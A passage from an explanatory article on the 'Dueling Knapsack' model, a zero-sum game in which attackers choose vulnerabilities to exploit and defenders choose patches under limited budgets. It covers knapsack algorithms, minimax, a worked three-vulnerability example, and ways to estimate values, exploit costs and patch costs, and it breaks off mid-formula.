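# Exploits against patches as a zero-sum knapsack game: how attackers and defenders spend limited budgets

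## Background: vulnerabilities, knapsack problems and zero-sum games

The game of exploits against patches is a mathematical model in which an attacker and a defender see the same list of weaknesses in the defender's software. The attacker chooses which ones to attack and the defender chooses which ones to repair, but neither has the budget to cover the whole list. For each unrepaired weakness that the attacker attacks, the defender loses some amount and the attacker gains the same amount. Goohs, Savin and colleagues (2024) named the one-round version Dueling Knapsack in *Adversarial Knapsack and Secondary Effects of Common Information for Cyber Operations*. They chose the name because each side has to solve a form of the knapsack problem, a puzzle about filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable things.

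### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a fault or weakness in a system's design or operation that endangers its security. An exploit is a repeatable script or piece of code that uses one specific vulnerability to compromise the system. A patch is a change to the code that removes the danger. Under these definitions, which follow Goohs and colleagues, an exploit works if its vulnerability is unpatched and fails otherwise.

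"Patching" can mean writing a patch, which the software's maker does, or installing it, which everyone who runs the software has to do. The defender in the game installs patches, which takes less work per patch than writing them but still takes some. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, written for the US standards agency NIST, list reasons why an organization may not patch at once. The maker may not have released a patch yet, or may have stopped supporting the product. The organization may have to wait for a scheduled outage or test the patch first, and testing takes up staff time and can still miss problems. It may also be short of resources and have to install other patches first. Souppaya and Scarfone concluded that many organizations were unable to keep up.

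That was in 2022, and the list has grown a great deal since. Its size is usually measured by the number of entries in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. A second tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI. No single organization runs all the affected software, but the numbers have risen sharply for individual products too. *There's only so much code* (Dontje and Younan, 2026) reports that Microsoft averaged about 100 security advisories a month before June 2026 and published 1,415 in October. In July, the maintainers of the Linux kernel published 432 CVEs in two days. *Linux kernel security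 faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (SC Media, 2026) cites a security architect at Akamai who says that reviewing and patching each one separately is becoming impractical.

Attackers also have limited budgets. Writing an exploit requires understanding the vulnerable component, and Goohs and colleagues assume that developing one costs ten to a hundred times as much as applying a patch. They offer no measurement for this, but the scarcity of ready-made exploits supports it. When they wrote, CVE listed nearly 200,000 vulnerabilities, while Metasploit, a widely used exploit library, held a little over 2,000 scripts. AI may be lowering the cost. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that Google's threat researchers think attackers may be using AI tools to compare software before and after a patch to work out what the patch repaired. After a flaw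 in BeyondTrust's software was disclosed, one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days and five more groups within a week.

Still, attackers use only a small part of the list. VulnCheck puts the exploited share at about 1.4%, and Dontje and Younan found that attackers had exploited 3 of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September release. A tight attack budget could explain this, but so could a limited need for exploits. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) relays the point that attackers need only enough working exploits to reach their targets and can reuse them against many organizations. An attacker who already has a way in may leave the other flaws alone even if they have the budget to exploit them.

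### The knapsack problem

Suppose for now that only one side makes choices. The 0-1 knapsack problem gives a chooser $n$ items, where item $i$ has value $v_i$ and cost $c_i$, and a budget $B$. The chooser wants the set of items with the largest total value among those whose total cost fits the budget:

$$\max \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i x_i \le B, \qquad x_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

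The variable $x_i$ is 1 if the chooser takes item $i$ and 0 otherwise. The problem is called "0-1" because the chooser can't take part of an item or take the same item twice.

The obvious greedy method can miss the best selection. It ranks the items by value per unit of cost, then goes down the list and takes whatever still fits. For example, a hiker who can carry 5 kg is choosing among a lamp (1 kg, value 3), a stove (2 kg, value 5) and a tent (3 kg, value 7). Their values per kilogram are 3, 2.5 and about 2.33, so the greedy method packs the lamp and the stove, for a total value of 8. The remaining 2 kg is too little for the tent. Packing the stove and the tent instead uses the full 5 kg and gives a value of 12.

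The greedy rule fails because it ignores the room left over at the end. The loss can be as large as you like. With a budget of 100, an item of cost 1 and value 2 beats an item of cost 100 and value 100 on the ranking, and then blocks it. There's a cheap repair, though: compare the greedy set with the single most valuable item and keep the better of the two. If every item fits the budget on its own, this always secures at least half of the best possible total. To see why, add to the items packed so far the first item that did not fit. This slightly overfull bag holds the items with the best ratios, so it is worth at least as much as any bag within the limit, and one of its two parts must be worth at least half of that. (If the hiker could saw items into pieces, the greedy rule would be exactly right. Lamp, stove and two thirds of the tent come to about 12.67.)

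Dynamic programming finds the true best set. It solves the problem for every smaller budget and every shorter list of items, and builds the answer up from those. Write $T(i,b)$ for the best total that the first $i$ items allow with budget $b$, and set $T(0,b)=0$. For each new item there are only two options, to leave it or to take it:

$$T(i,b) = \max\{\,T(i-1,b),\; v_i + T(i-1,\,b-c_i)\,\}.$$

If $c_i > b$, the item does not fit and only the first option remains. For the hiker the table looks like this:

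| Items allowed | 0 kg | 1 kg | 2 kg | 3 kg | 4 kg | 5 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| lamp, stove | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| lamp, stove, tent | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

The last cell is the larger of 8 (no tent) and 7 + 5 = 12 (the tent, plus the best use of the remaining 2 kg). Reading the table backwards shows which items to pack. The 12 differs from the 8 above it, so the tent is packed. That leaves 2 kg, where the 5 differs from the 3 above it, so the stove is packed too and the bag is full.

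The table has one row per item and one column per unit of budget, so the running time grows with $n \times B$. For 1,000 vulnerabilities and 400 staff hours, the table has about 400,000 cells, which a laptop can fill almost instantly. Trying every subset of 50 items would take about a quadrillion checks. But the method needs costs in whole units, and measuring the same problem in minutes instead of hours makes the table sixty times as wide. Each extra digit in the budget multiplies the work by ten. Computer scientists call this running time pseudo-polynomial because it is polynomial in the size of the numbers but exponential in the number of digits needed to write them down.

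The method is consistent with the knapsack problem being NP-hard, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the bad cases for the knapsack problem need very large numbers. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, meaning in a time bounded by some fixed power of the input's length. A problem is NP-hard if a quick algorithm for it would give a quick algorithm for every problem in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that no quick algorithm exists for any NP-hard problem.

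*Reducing Attack Surface by Learning Adversarial Bag of Tricks* (Goohs, Mier and colleagues, 2022) treats patch planning as a knapsack problem. The defender has far less capacity than the network needs, and picks the patches that remove the most hazard within the budget. Each patch has a fixed preparation cost plus a cost per machine. Standard optimization software usually solves such problems easily. In the basic version, the attacker picks vulnerabilities at random, with a frequency proportional to a public hazard score, an assumption the paper itself calls overly simplistic. A real attacker can look at the same scores, guess which patches the defender will install, and target the vulnerabilities that remain.

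### Zero-sum games

Game theory deals with choices of this sort, where the best move depends on what someone else does. A two-player game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains, the other loses. A single table of numbers therefore describes the game completely. The rows are one player's options, the columns are the other's, and each cell holds the amount that the row player gains and the column player loses.

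In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin at the same time. The row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **Tails** | −1 | 1 |

A pure strategy is a definite choice, such as heads. If the row player always shows heads, an opponent who notices will always show tails, so the most a pure strategy can guarantee the row player is −1. Likewise, the column player can guarantee only that they lose no more than 1. The gap between these two guarantees is 2, and each player can keep second-guessing the other forever.

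Players can close the gap with mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over the pure strategies from which each player draws the actual move. If the row player shows heads with probability $p$, their expected payoff is $2p-1$ against heads and $1-2p$ against tails. The smaller of the two is largest at $p=\tfrac12$, where both are 0. The column player can likewise hold the row player to 0 by showing heads with probability $\tfrac12$.

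If the payoff for matching on heads rises from 1 to 3, the row player should show heads less often. The column player now has more reason to avoid heads, so a row player who favoured it would often face tails. When the row player shows heads with probability $p$, the expected payoff is $4p-1$ against heads and $1-2p$ against tails. These are equal at $p=\tfrac13$, which guarantees the row player an expected payoff of $\tfrac13$. The column player's best mix also puts $\tfrac13$ on heads, and it limits the row player to that same payoff.

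It is no accident that the two guarantees meet. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that they do so in every zero-sum game in which both players have finitely many pure strategies. If $A$ is the table of payoffs, and $x$ and $y$ are the two players' mixed strategies, the minimax theorem says

$$\max_x \min_y \; x^{\top} A y \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^{\top} A y .$$

On the left, the row player commits to a mixed strategy first and the column player responds. On the right, the order is reversed. Going first is never an advantage here, so the left side is at most the right side in any game. By the theorem, the two sides are equal when mixed strategies are allowed, so going first is not a disadvantage either. A player can announce the probabilities and be no worse off, provided that the strategy drawn stays hidden. The common number is the value of the game, which is different from the value of an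 item in a knapsack. A pair of mixed strategies that guarantees this value for both players is an equilibrium, since neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

In the game between exploits and patches, a pure strategy is a plan, meaning a set of vulnerabilities whose total cost fits the budget, and a mixed strategy is a mixed plan. A finite list of vulnerabilities allows only finitely many plans, so the theorem applies. The solution can still be hard to find, because with 50 vulnerabilities the payoff table could have up to a quadrillion rows.

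### Security games and two predecessors

Security games are models in which a defender has too few resources to protect every target and an attacker decides where to strike. The resources may be guards, patrols, inspections or, on a computer network, hours of staff time. In many of these models the attacker watches the defender's routine before choosing a target, and in others both sides choose at once. Randomizing helps the defender for the same reason it helps a player in matching pennies. Often the attacker picks just one target, and the attack uses up no resources. The problem is harder when the attacker has a budget and can hit several targets in one round, and two well-known games each include part of it.

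The first is Colonel Blotto, which the mathematician Émile Borel described in 1921. Two commanders each divide a fixed number of soldiers among several battlefields, and the side with more soldiers on a field wins it. Both sides therefore have limited budgets, and soldiers sent to one field are unavailable for the others. But the game has no exploits or patches. A commander can win a field by sending more soldiers than the opponent, whereas an attacker cannot overcome a patch by spending more on the exploit it blocks. Goohs and colleagues add that some vulnerabilities give an attacker only partial access or none, which the game does not capture because a field is simply conquered. They also object that Blotto games usually assume both sides know the full situation, while much of real network conflict happens in secret.

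*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012) introduced a game of the same name that is mainly about secrecy. An attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password or a secret key. Either can seize it at any moment, at a cost, and neither knows who holds it until making a move. Each player's benefit is the share of time in control minus the average cost of moving. The two shares add up to one, but neither player receives the other's move costs, so the game is not zero-sum. If the defender's move cost is low enough, the defender can move so often that the attacker does best to give up. The rules don't limit total spending, and Goohs and colleagues object that an optimal plan may therefore be one that nobody has the means to carry out. A later extension, *FlipThem*, covers several resources at once.

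Goohs and colleagues borrowed the idea of hidden control of machines from FlipIt and gave both sides a Blotto-style budget in every time step. Dueling Knapsack is the game the two sides play within one time step.

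## Writing down the game

Dueling Knapsack starts from a list of $n$ vulnerabilities that both sides can see. If the attacker exploits vulnerability $i$ and the defender has not patched it, the attacker gains its value $\mu_i$ and the defender loses the same amount. Each vulnerability has an exploit cost $w_i^a$ and a patch cost $w_i^d$, which may differ. The attacker can spend at most $W_a$ on exploits, and the defender can spend at most $W_d$ on patches.

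Let $x_i$ be 1 if the attacker exploits vulnerability $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the defender patches it and 0 otherwise. (The minimax theorem above used $x$ and $y$ for mixed strategies. From here on they stand for definite plans.) The product $x_i(1-y_i)$ equals 1 only when the attacker exploits $i$ and the defender has left it unpatched. Goohs and colleagues therefore write the attacker's problem as

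$$\max_x \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mu_i x_i (1-y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^a x_i \le W_a,$$

and the defender's as

$$\min_y \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mu_i x_i (1-y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^d y_i \le W_d.$$

In the earlier patch-planning model of Goohs and colleagues, only $y$ was a choice. Here $x$ is one too.

Multiplying out the sum shows what the defender can affect:

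$$\sum_i \mu_i x_i (1-y_i) \;=\; \sum_i \mu_i x_i \;-\; \sum_i \mu_i x_i y_i .$$

The first term on the right is what the exploit plan would earn if nothing were patched, so it doesn't depend on the patch plan. The second is what the patches save. For a fixed exploit plan, the defender therefore minimises the loss by maximising $\sum_i \mu_i x_i y_i$, the total value of the vulnerabilities that appear in both plans. Patching a vulnerability that the attacker doesn't exploit saves nothing, however dangerous it is. Goohs and colleagues describe the defender's logic as matching and the attacker's as avoidance.

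They also say that either version of the defender's problem can be paired with the attacker's. Both versions do lead the defender to the same choice of plan. They differ by $\sum_i \mu_i x_i$, which doesn't depend on the patch plan, so the defender ranks patch plans in the same order under both, even against a mixed exploit plan. But only the original version is zero-sum. If the defender's payoff is the value saved, the two players' payoffs add up to $\sum_i \mu_i x_i$, which changes with the exploit plan. The attacker's problem also can't be rewritten as minimising the overlap, because the attacker could then reach the minimum by exploiting nothing.

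### From a hacking contest to one formula

Goohs and colleagues derived these formulas from capture-the-flag contests, in which teams defend their own machines while breaking into other teams'. Several of the same researchers had already studied such contests. In *Understanding Human Behavior in Cyber Operations* (Savin, Asseri and colleagues, 2023), two teams of four played one on the training platform Hack The Box.

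*King of the Hill* (Bock, Hughey and Levin, 2018) describes a contest close to the full model. Each team enters a network at a different point, breaks into machines and claims them by sending a request to a scoring program. Every two minutes, the program gives each team one point for every machine the team holds that is still responding, plus one for each critical service still running there. Later rounds count for more. In a trial with a university class, four teams played for three hours.

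In the full model of Goohs and colleagues, time runs in steps, and machine $j$ pays $\mu_j$ per step to whoever controls it. Player $e$ wants to maximise

$$U_e = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \delta^k \mu_j \Gamma_{jke},$$

where $\Gamma_{jke}$ is 1 if player $e$ controls machine $j$ at step $k$, and $\delta$ is a discount factor, at most 1, that can make later steps count for less. In each step a player has one limited budget for patching its own machines and exploiting others that it can reach. Attackers can scan a machine to see what software it runs, but only its owner knows which patches are in place. A successful exploit hands control to the attacker from the next step on.

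Goohs and colleagues get Dueling Knapsack from that game by keeping a single step and setting $\delta=1$. One player only attacks, while the other starts with every contested machine and only patches. The attacker's gain is then the total value of the machines it takes over.

The paper's formula for whether a machine falls has a slip in it. It multiplies $x_i(1-y_i)$ over the vulnerabilities $i$. Taken literally, that product is 1 only if the attacker exploits every vulnerability on the machine and the defender patches none of them. Elsewhere in the paper, one unpatched vulnerability is enough to take a machine. The formula for that rule is

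$$1-\prod_{i}\bigl(1-x_{ij}(1-y_{ij})\bigr),$$

where $x_{ij}$ and $y_{ij}$ refer to vulnerability $i$ on machine $j$. The slip does no harm to Dueling Knapsack, because Goohs and colleagues go on to assume a single factor, meaning one vulnerable component per machine. With one factor, both expressions reduce to $x(1-y)$. Anyone who wants to put several vulnerabilities back on a machine needs the second one.

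Dueling Knapsack gives each vulnerability its own value, which can misstate the payoff when several vulnerabilities affect the same machine. Suppose a machine worth 10 has two vulnerabilities, and either one gives full control. An attacker earns 10 by exploiting one or both, and patching only one saves nothing if the attacker uses the other. If the game lists the vulnerabilities as two items worth 10 each, an attacker who exploits both appears to earn 20, while listing them at 5 each makes an attacker who exploits only one appear to earn 5. The machines in King of the Hill had several vulnerabilities each, and machines in the networks that Goohs and colleagues simulated could have up to ten. Of everything the game leaves out, this overlap probably matters most to a defender, who may have to patch every vulnerability in a machine before any of the patches help.

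The same assumption simplifies the costs. The full model still includes the fixed preparation cost from the earlier patch-planning model. If preparation costs 10 and each installation costs 1, patching fifty machines costs 60. Treating the machines as fifty separate items would count the preparation cost fifty times, for a total of 550. A planner can avoid this overcount by treating all fifty as one item of cost 60, but then the defender has to patch all of them or none.

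Dueling Knapsack also leaves out network position. Teams in King of the Hill had to pivot, using one captured machine to reach the next. Machines that linked two parts of the network were worth holding for the access they gave, and the machines behind them carried more points because they were harder to reach. In Dueling Knapsack the attacker can reach every item from the start. A defender can raise $\mu_i$ for a well-connected machine, but that number then stays the same no matter which other machines are captured.

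With only one round, nobody can retake a machine or save an exploit for later. In King of the Hill, a team that captured a machine had good reason to patch the hole it had used, and Bock and colleagues expected machines to change hands until they became too secure to take. In their full model, Goohs and colleagues allow a player to remove a patch, since the reopened hole could be a way back in if the machine were lost. A defender has no reason to do that in a single round. Splitting the roles also removes a choice that contestants constantly face, whether to spend the next hour on attack or on defence.

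### An example with three vulnerabilities

The smallest interesting case has three vulnerabilities, an attack budget of 4 and a patch budget of 2.

| Vulnerability | Value | Exploit cost | Patch cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Three vulnerabilities have eight subsets. The attacker can afford five of them: nothing, {A}, {B}, {C} and {B,C}. Adding B or C to A would cost 5, which is over budget. The defender can afford the same five sets, since A alone uses up the patch budget and B and C together do too. (The two lists needn't agree in general. With a patch budget of 3, the defender could also patch A together with B or C.)

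Each cell below gives the total value of the vulnerabilities that the attacker exploits and the defender has not patched.

| Exploit plan | Patch nothing | Patch {A} | Patch {B} | Patch {C} | Patch {B,C} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {A} | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| {B} | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| {C} | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| {B,C} | 11 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

For instance, if the attacker exploits {B,C} and the defender patches {B}, only C gets through and the payoff is 5.

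Most of this table is unnecessary. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, say that one row dominates another if every entry in it is at least as large as the entry in the same column of the other. The row player then loses nothing by never using the dominated row. Compare the rows for {B,C} and {B}: 11, 11, 5, 6, 0 against 6, 6, 0, 6, 0. The attacker can cross out {B}, and the same comparison removes {C} and the empty plan. The defender wants small numbers, so for columns the test runs the other way. Patching {B,C} never costs the defender more than patching {B}, {C} or nothing. That leaves two plans on each side:

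| | Patch {A} | Patch {B,C} |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploit {A}** | 0 | 10 |
| **Exploit {B,C}** | 11 | 0 |

Adding an exploit to a plan can't lower the payoff, and adding a patch can't raise it, so each side can drop any plan that leaves enough budget for one more vulnerability. A large game can still have too many plans left to write down. If 50 vulnerabilities all cost the same and the attacker can afford 25, about 126 trillion exploit plans use the whole budget, and this rule removes none of them.

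Ganzfried (2025), in *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games*, distinguishes strict dominance, where one strategy does better against everything the opponent might do, from weak dominance, where it never does worse and does better at least once. The dominance in this example is only weak. For example, exploiting {B,C} and exploiting {B} both earn 6 if the defender patches {C}. Removing weakly dominated strategies can lose some equilibria, but it never creates new ones, so any equilibrium of the small table is also an equilibrium of the large one. No equilibria are lost here, because against the other side's best mixed plan, every plan crossed out above does strictly worse than the two that remain.

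The small table is matching pennies with uneven stakes. If each side took the most valuable set that fit its budget, both would choose {B,C}, which is worth 11 against 10 for A. The attacker would then earn nothing, when exploiting A would have earned 10. In each of the four cells, one side would do better by switching plans, so both sides have to randomize between the two plans.

### The exploit-market game

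The defender's limit doesn't have to be a budget. *Data Driven Game Theoretic Cyber Threat Mitigation* (Robertson, Paliath and colleagues, 2016) describes a game around exploits for sale on darknet markets. The attacker also has a budget and buys a set of exploits at the listed prices. The defender chooses which vulnerabilities to leave exposed, and has to expose enough of them to keep the required software running.

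Each required application comes with one or more sets of vulnerabilities, and it runs if the defender exposes every vulnerability in at least one of its sets. For example, a web application might run on either of two database programs, each with its own vulnerabilities, so the defender has to accept those of one program or the other. If no applications were required, the defender could avoid all losses by exposing no vulnerabilities.

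The attacker's side differs as well, because prices belong to exploits, not to vulnerabilities. A single exploit may open several vulnerabilities, and two exploits may open the same one. In Robertson, Diab and colleagues (2016), in *Darknet Mining and Game Theory for Enhanced Cyber Threat Intelligence*, a longer account of the game, an analyst had to specify by hand which exploit opens what. If $F(E)$ is the set of vulnerabilities that the purchased exploits $E$ open, and $D$ is the set that the defender exposes, the usual payoff is

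$$|F(E)\cap D|,$$

the number of exposed vulnerabilities that the attacker can exploit. Every vulnerability counts as 1, and buying two exploits for the same one brings no extra gain.

The three-vulnerability example shows how close the two games are. Suppose the defender must run one application, which works if either A alone or both B and C are exposed. Exposing more than necessary never helps, so the defender exposes {A} or {B,C}. The attacker can buy one exploit per vulnerability, with the same costs and budget of 4 as before. If the payoff adds up values instead of counting vulnerabilities, exposing either set has the same effect as patching the other, so the payoff table is the one above, with entries 0, 10, 11 and 0. Under the original counting rule, the 10 becomes 1 and the 11 becomes 2, which makes B and C together look twice as bad as A.

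The need to keep required software running can therefore limit patching as a budget does, and a real organization is likely to face both limits. A planner can combine them by allowing only patch plans that fit the budget and keep the applications running. Robertson and colleagues define mixed plans and work out replies to them, but they do not solve their game, and they leave methods for constructing good mixed plans to future work.

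### Six assumptions

The formulas at the start of this section rest on six assumptions, and a change to any of them gives a different game.

1. **The payoffs are equal and opposite.** In a capture-the-flag contest this follows from the scoring, since the attacker collects the points that the defender stops collecting. It also requires that unspent budget be worth nothing. An attacker who exploits only A in the example has 1 unit left over and gets no benefit from it. If attackers could keep what they saved, their payoff would be the value gained minus the cost, and the two sides' payoffs would no longer cancel.

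2. **Values add up.** Exploiting B and C earns 6 + 5 = 11, with nothing deducted for overlap and no bonus for the combination. Two vulnerabilities on one machine can break this rule by duplicating each other, as shown above. Exploits that work only in combination break it in the opposite direction. Robertson and colleagues rule out such bonuses in their own payoff conditions, although they planned to add "blended threats", where a set of exploits affects more vulnerabilities than its members do separately.

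3. **Both sides know the costs.** They also know the list of vulnerabilities, the values and the two budgets. Goohs and colleagues rely on public vulnerability scores for the values and assume that both cost functions are common knowledge. Without the other side's costs and budget, a player can't tell which plans that side can afford, and so can't fill in the payoff table. A vulnerability that only the attacker has discovered isn't in the game at all.

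4. **The two sides choose simultaneously.** What matters is secrecy, not timing. In the full model of Goohs and colleagues, patches take effect before exploits within each step, but the attacker has to choose without seeing them. If the attacker can look first, the game becomes knapsack interdiction and mixing no longer protects the defender.

5. **There is one round.** Each side spends its budget once, and nothing carries over. An exploit that took months to write has the same standing as one that the attacker can use only today, and a patch brings no benefit beyond the current round.

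6. **Patches always work.** If $y_i=1$, the attacker gets nothing from vulnerability $i$. The formula also makes every exploit succeed against an unpatched vulnerability, but that part is easy to relax. If an exploit works 80% of the time, a planner can multiply $\mu_i$ by 0.8 and leave the rest of the game alone. For patches that work only with probability $r_i$, the factor $1-y_i$ becomes $1-r_i y_i$. The game is still zero-sum, but the attacker may now find it worthwhile to exploit a vulnerability that the defender is certain to patch.

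## Setting the values, costs and budgets

To use the game, a planner needs the attacker's and defender's budgets, as well as a value, an exploit cost and a patch cost for every vulnerability. A defender can estimate its own patch costs and patch budget from its records, but it has to infer the attacker's costs and budget from outside evidence. The values are also harder to estimate than they seem.

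Only the proportions among the values matter, because multiplying every value by the same number multiplies every payoff by that number and leaves both sides' choices unchanged. Similarly, multiplying one side's budget and all its costs by the same number doesn't change which plans fit the budget. A planner can therefore measure exploit costs in dollars and patch costs in staff hours without converting between them.

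### Values

The value of a vulnerability is what the defender loses when an attacker exploits it. That depends on what the affected machines do for their owner, so no public database can list it. Planners usually use one of three public sources instead.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity on a scale that goes up to 10. In their 2022 patch-planning model, Goohs and colleagues multiplied each CVSS score by the number of affected machines, so ten machines with a vulnerability rated 5 count as much as five machines with one rated 10. But a score of 10 doesn't necessarily mean twice the damage of a score of 5, and the game depends on such ratios because it adds values. Suppose the values in the running example, 10 for A, 6 for B and 5 for C, were severity scores. B and C together are worth 11, which is more than A. Squaring the scores keeps them in the same order, but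 A is then worth 100 and B and C together only 61. A planner who knows only the order therefore can't tell which plan is worth more.

The CVSS base score combines a vulnerability's impact with how easy it is to exploit. The game's exploit cost already accounts for ease of exploitation, so a planner who uses the whole score as the vulnerability's value counts that ease twice.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) forecasts whether anyone will observe attackers exploiting a vulnerability. According to Jiang, Oo and colleagues (2025), in *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules*, the original version estimated the probability of exploitation within 12 months of disclosure, and a later evaluation checked the scores against activity in the following 30 days. A probability is at least a number that one can sensibly multiply. The trouble is that the attacker's choice is what the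 game is supposed to work out. Scaling the values down by EPSS builds an answer into the question, and the answer comes from attackers' behaviour under present patching habits, which may change when defenders change theirs. (The chance that an exploit works is different, because it doesn't depend on what the attacker chooses.)

The third source is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept since 2021. It lists only vulnerabilities that someone has observed an attacker exploiting. An entry is good evidence that a working exploit exists, so it is more useful for setting the exploit cost than the value. The catalogue doesn't measure damage, and it omits vulnerabilities that attackers haven't yet used, or have used without being caught, however much harm they could do.

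For US federal civilian agencies, the catalogue came with orders attached. Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 22-01 gave them deadlines for patching the listed vulnerabilities, although it set no penalty for missing them, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* points out. CISA replaced it on 10 June 2026. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline depends on four questions:

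- Is the affected machine exposed to the public internet?
- Is the vulnerability in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
- Does the exploit give partial or total control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every entry in CVE, and each agency has to answer the first for itself. If all four answers are the worst case, the agency has three days to patch, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the government's programme for approving cloud services, chose the same date to make its matching rules mandatory. The directive also accepts that agencies can't patch everything at once, and CISA (2026) describes it as requiring quick action on high-risk vulnerabilities "while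 deferring action for lower-risk vulnerabilities".

The four questions are a better guide than any single score, but they still don't give a value. Exposure and degree of control bear on the loss, while KEV status and automation have more to do with the attacker's cost of causing it. A deadline gives only a priority, so a vulnerability with a three-day deadline won't necessarily cause ten times the loss of one with a thirty-day deadline.

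Jiang and colleagues go a step further and turn attributes like these into numbers for a simulated game. Each affected machine gets a loss weight of

$$\rho\,(1+z),$$

where $\rho$ is 1 if the vulnerability faces the internet and 0.25 if it doesn't, and $z$ is 1 if attackers can automate the exploit and 0 if they can't. An automatable vulnerability on 100 internal machines then has a total weight of 50 per period. One that faces the internet on 40 machines, but that attackers can't automate, has a weight of 40. These weights can be added, which CVSS scores can't. But the 0.25 and the doubling for automation are invented, and Jiang and colleagues say plainly that they have not calibrated the model to data.

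A defender would probably do better to estimate the cost of losing each machine directly, from things like lost business and the work of rebuilding it. This is also closer to the contests the game is based on. In the full model of Goohs and colleagues, the payoff comes from the points attached to a machine, and the hazard score of a vulnerability is a separate quantity. But a defender's estimates of its own losses are private, so an attacker is unlikely to have the same figures. Public scores at least fit the assumption that both sides know the values.

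### Exploit costs

An attacker can buy an exploit or develop one. Robertson and colleagues used 2015 asking prices from darknet markets, which ranged from a few hundred dollars to somewhat over $10,000. An exploit can sell for much less than it cost to develop because the seller can sell it to several buyers. These prices are now mostly of historical interest because AI has changed the cost of developing an exploit.

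The largest recent figure comes from OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026. It describes an automated pipeline that searched the Linux kernel for local privilege escalation vulnerabilities, which let someone who can already run a program on a machine take full control of it. In one run, the pipeline validated 948 of these vulnerabilities and generated patches, at a cost of $1.2 million in API fees, or a little under $1,270 per vulnerability. Jiang and colleagues, in a 2026 revision of their paper, cite OpenAI's more exact averages of $359 per working exploit for the development stage alone and $1,279 for the whole workflow. OpenAI presents both averages as upper bounds.

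Of the two figures, $359 is the closer match for Dueling Knapsack, because both sides already know every vulnerability in the game and the attacker doesn't have to pay to find them. However, the model that did this work is not on sale. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as an unreleased OpenAI cyber model.

In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) used only models that anyone can buy. They gave AI agents the public patches for Linux kernel vulnerabilities and had them work backwards to exploits for Android phones, which run a version of that kernel. Each exploit had to start from an ordinary app, with the phone's normal protections switched on. The agents had no web search, so they couldn't copy published exploits. Out of 152 candidate vulnerabilities, the agents triggered 38 and produced working exploits for 17. A successful exploit took a median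 of 14.3 hours of agent time and $321 in API charges. The exploits had a median success rate of 90% on repeated trials, and 12 of 14 trials on real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones succeeded.

The similarity between the $321 and the $359 probably doesn't mean much, because the $321 is a median over the 17 successes only. An attacker also pays for failed attempts, which can't be identified in advance. OpenAI's $1,279 includes them, since it is roughly the cost of the whole run divided by the number of exploits that worked. Neither figure covers the salaries of the people who built the pipelines. All of these exploits also need a foothold on the machine, so an attacker coming in from the internet would have to pay for at least one more exploit.

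The game also needs a cost for each vulnerability, which an average doesn't provide. In the Android study, 21 vulnerabilities were within the agents' reach, but the agents produced no exploit for them. A planner can conclude at most that exploiting them would have cost more than the agents spent, and some may be impossible to exploit.

Any cost estimate a planner chooses will soon be out of date. In *The falling cost of a hack*, the security company Xint tested seven generally available models on one critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The flaw was out of reach in May, cost $43 to find in July and cost about $4 in September. These figures cover a single flaw and the cost of finding it, not exploiting it, and Xint sells security testing. Still, a planner who updates exploit costs once a year could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

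### Patch costs

The 2022 model of Goohs and colleagues gives patching $n$ machines the cost

$$c(n)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } n=0,\\ b+m\,n & \text{if } n>0.\end{cases}$$

Here $b$ is the fixed preparation cost, in which a planner can include testing and scheduling, and $m$ is the installation cost per machine.

The fixed part of a patch's cost breaks the simple knapsack form, in which each item has one cost regardless of which other items are chosen. Suppose patch P takes 10 hours to prepare and 1 hour per machine, while patch Q takes 2 hours to prepare and 3 hours per machine. Each applies to ten machines, and protecting a machine is worth 1. With 11 hours, the defender can protect three machines using Q but only one using P. With 20 hours, Q protects six machines and P protects all ten. Neither patch has a fixed value per hour, so the greedy method can't rank them.

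The usual remedy is to add a yes-or-no variable $z_i$ for whether the defender prepares patch $i$ at all. If $n_i$ is the number of machines that get the patch, and $N_i$ is the number that need it, the budget constraint becomes

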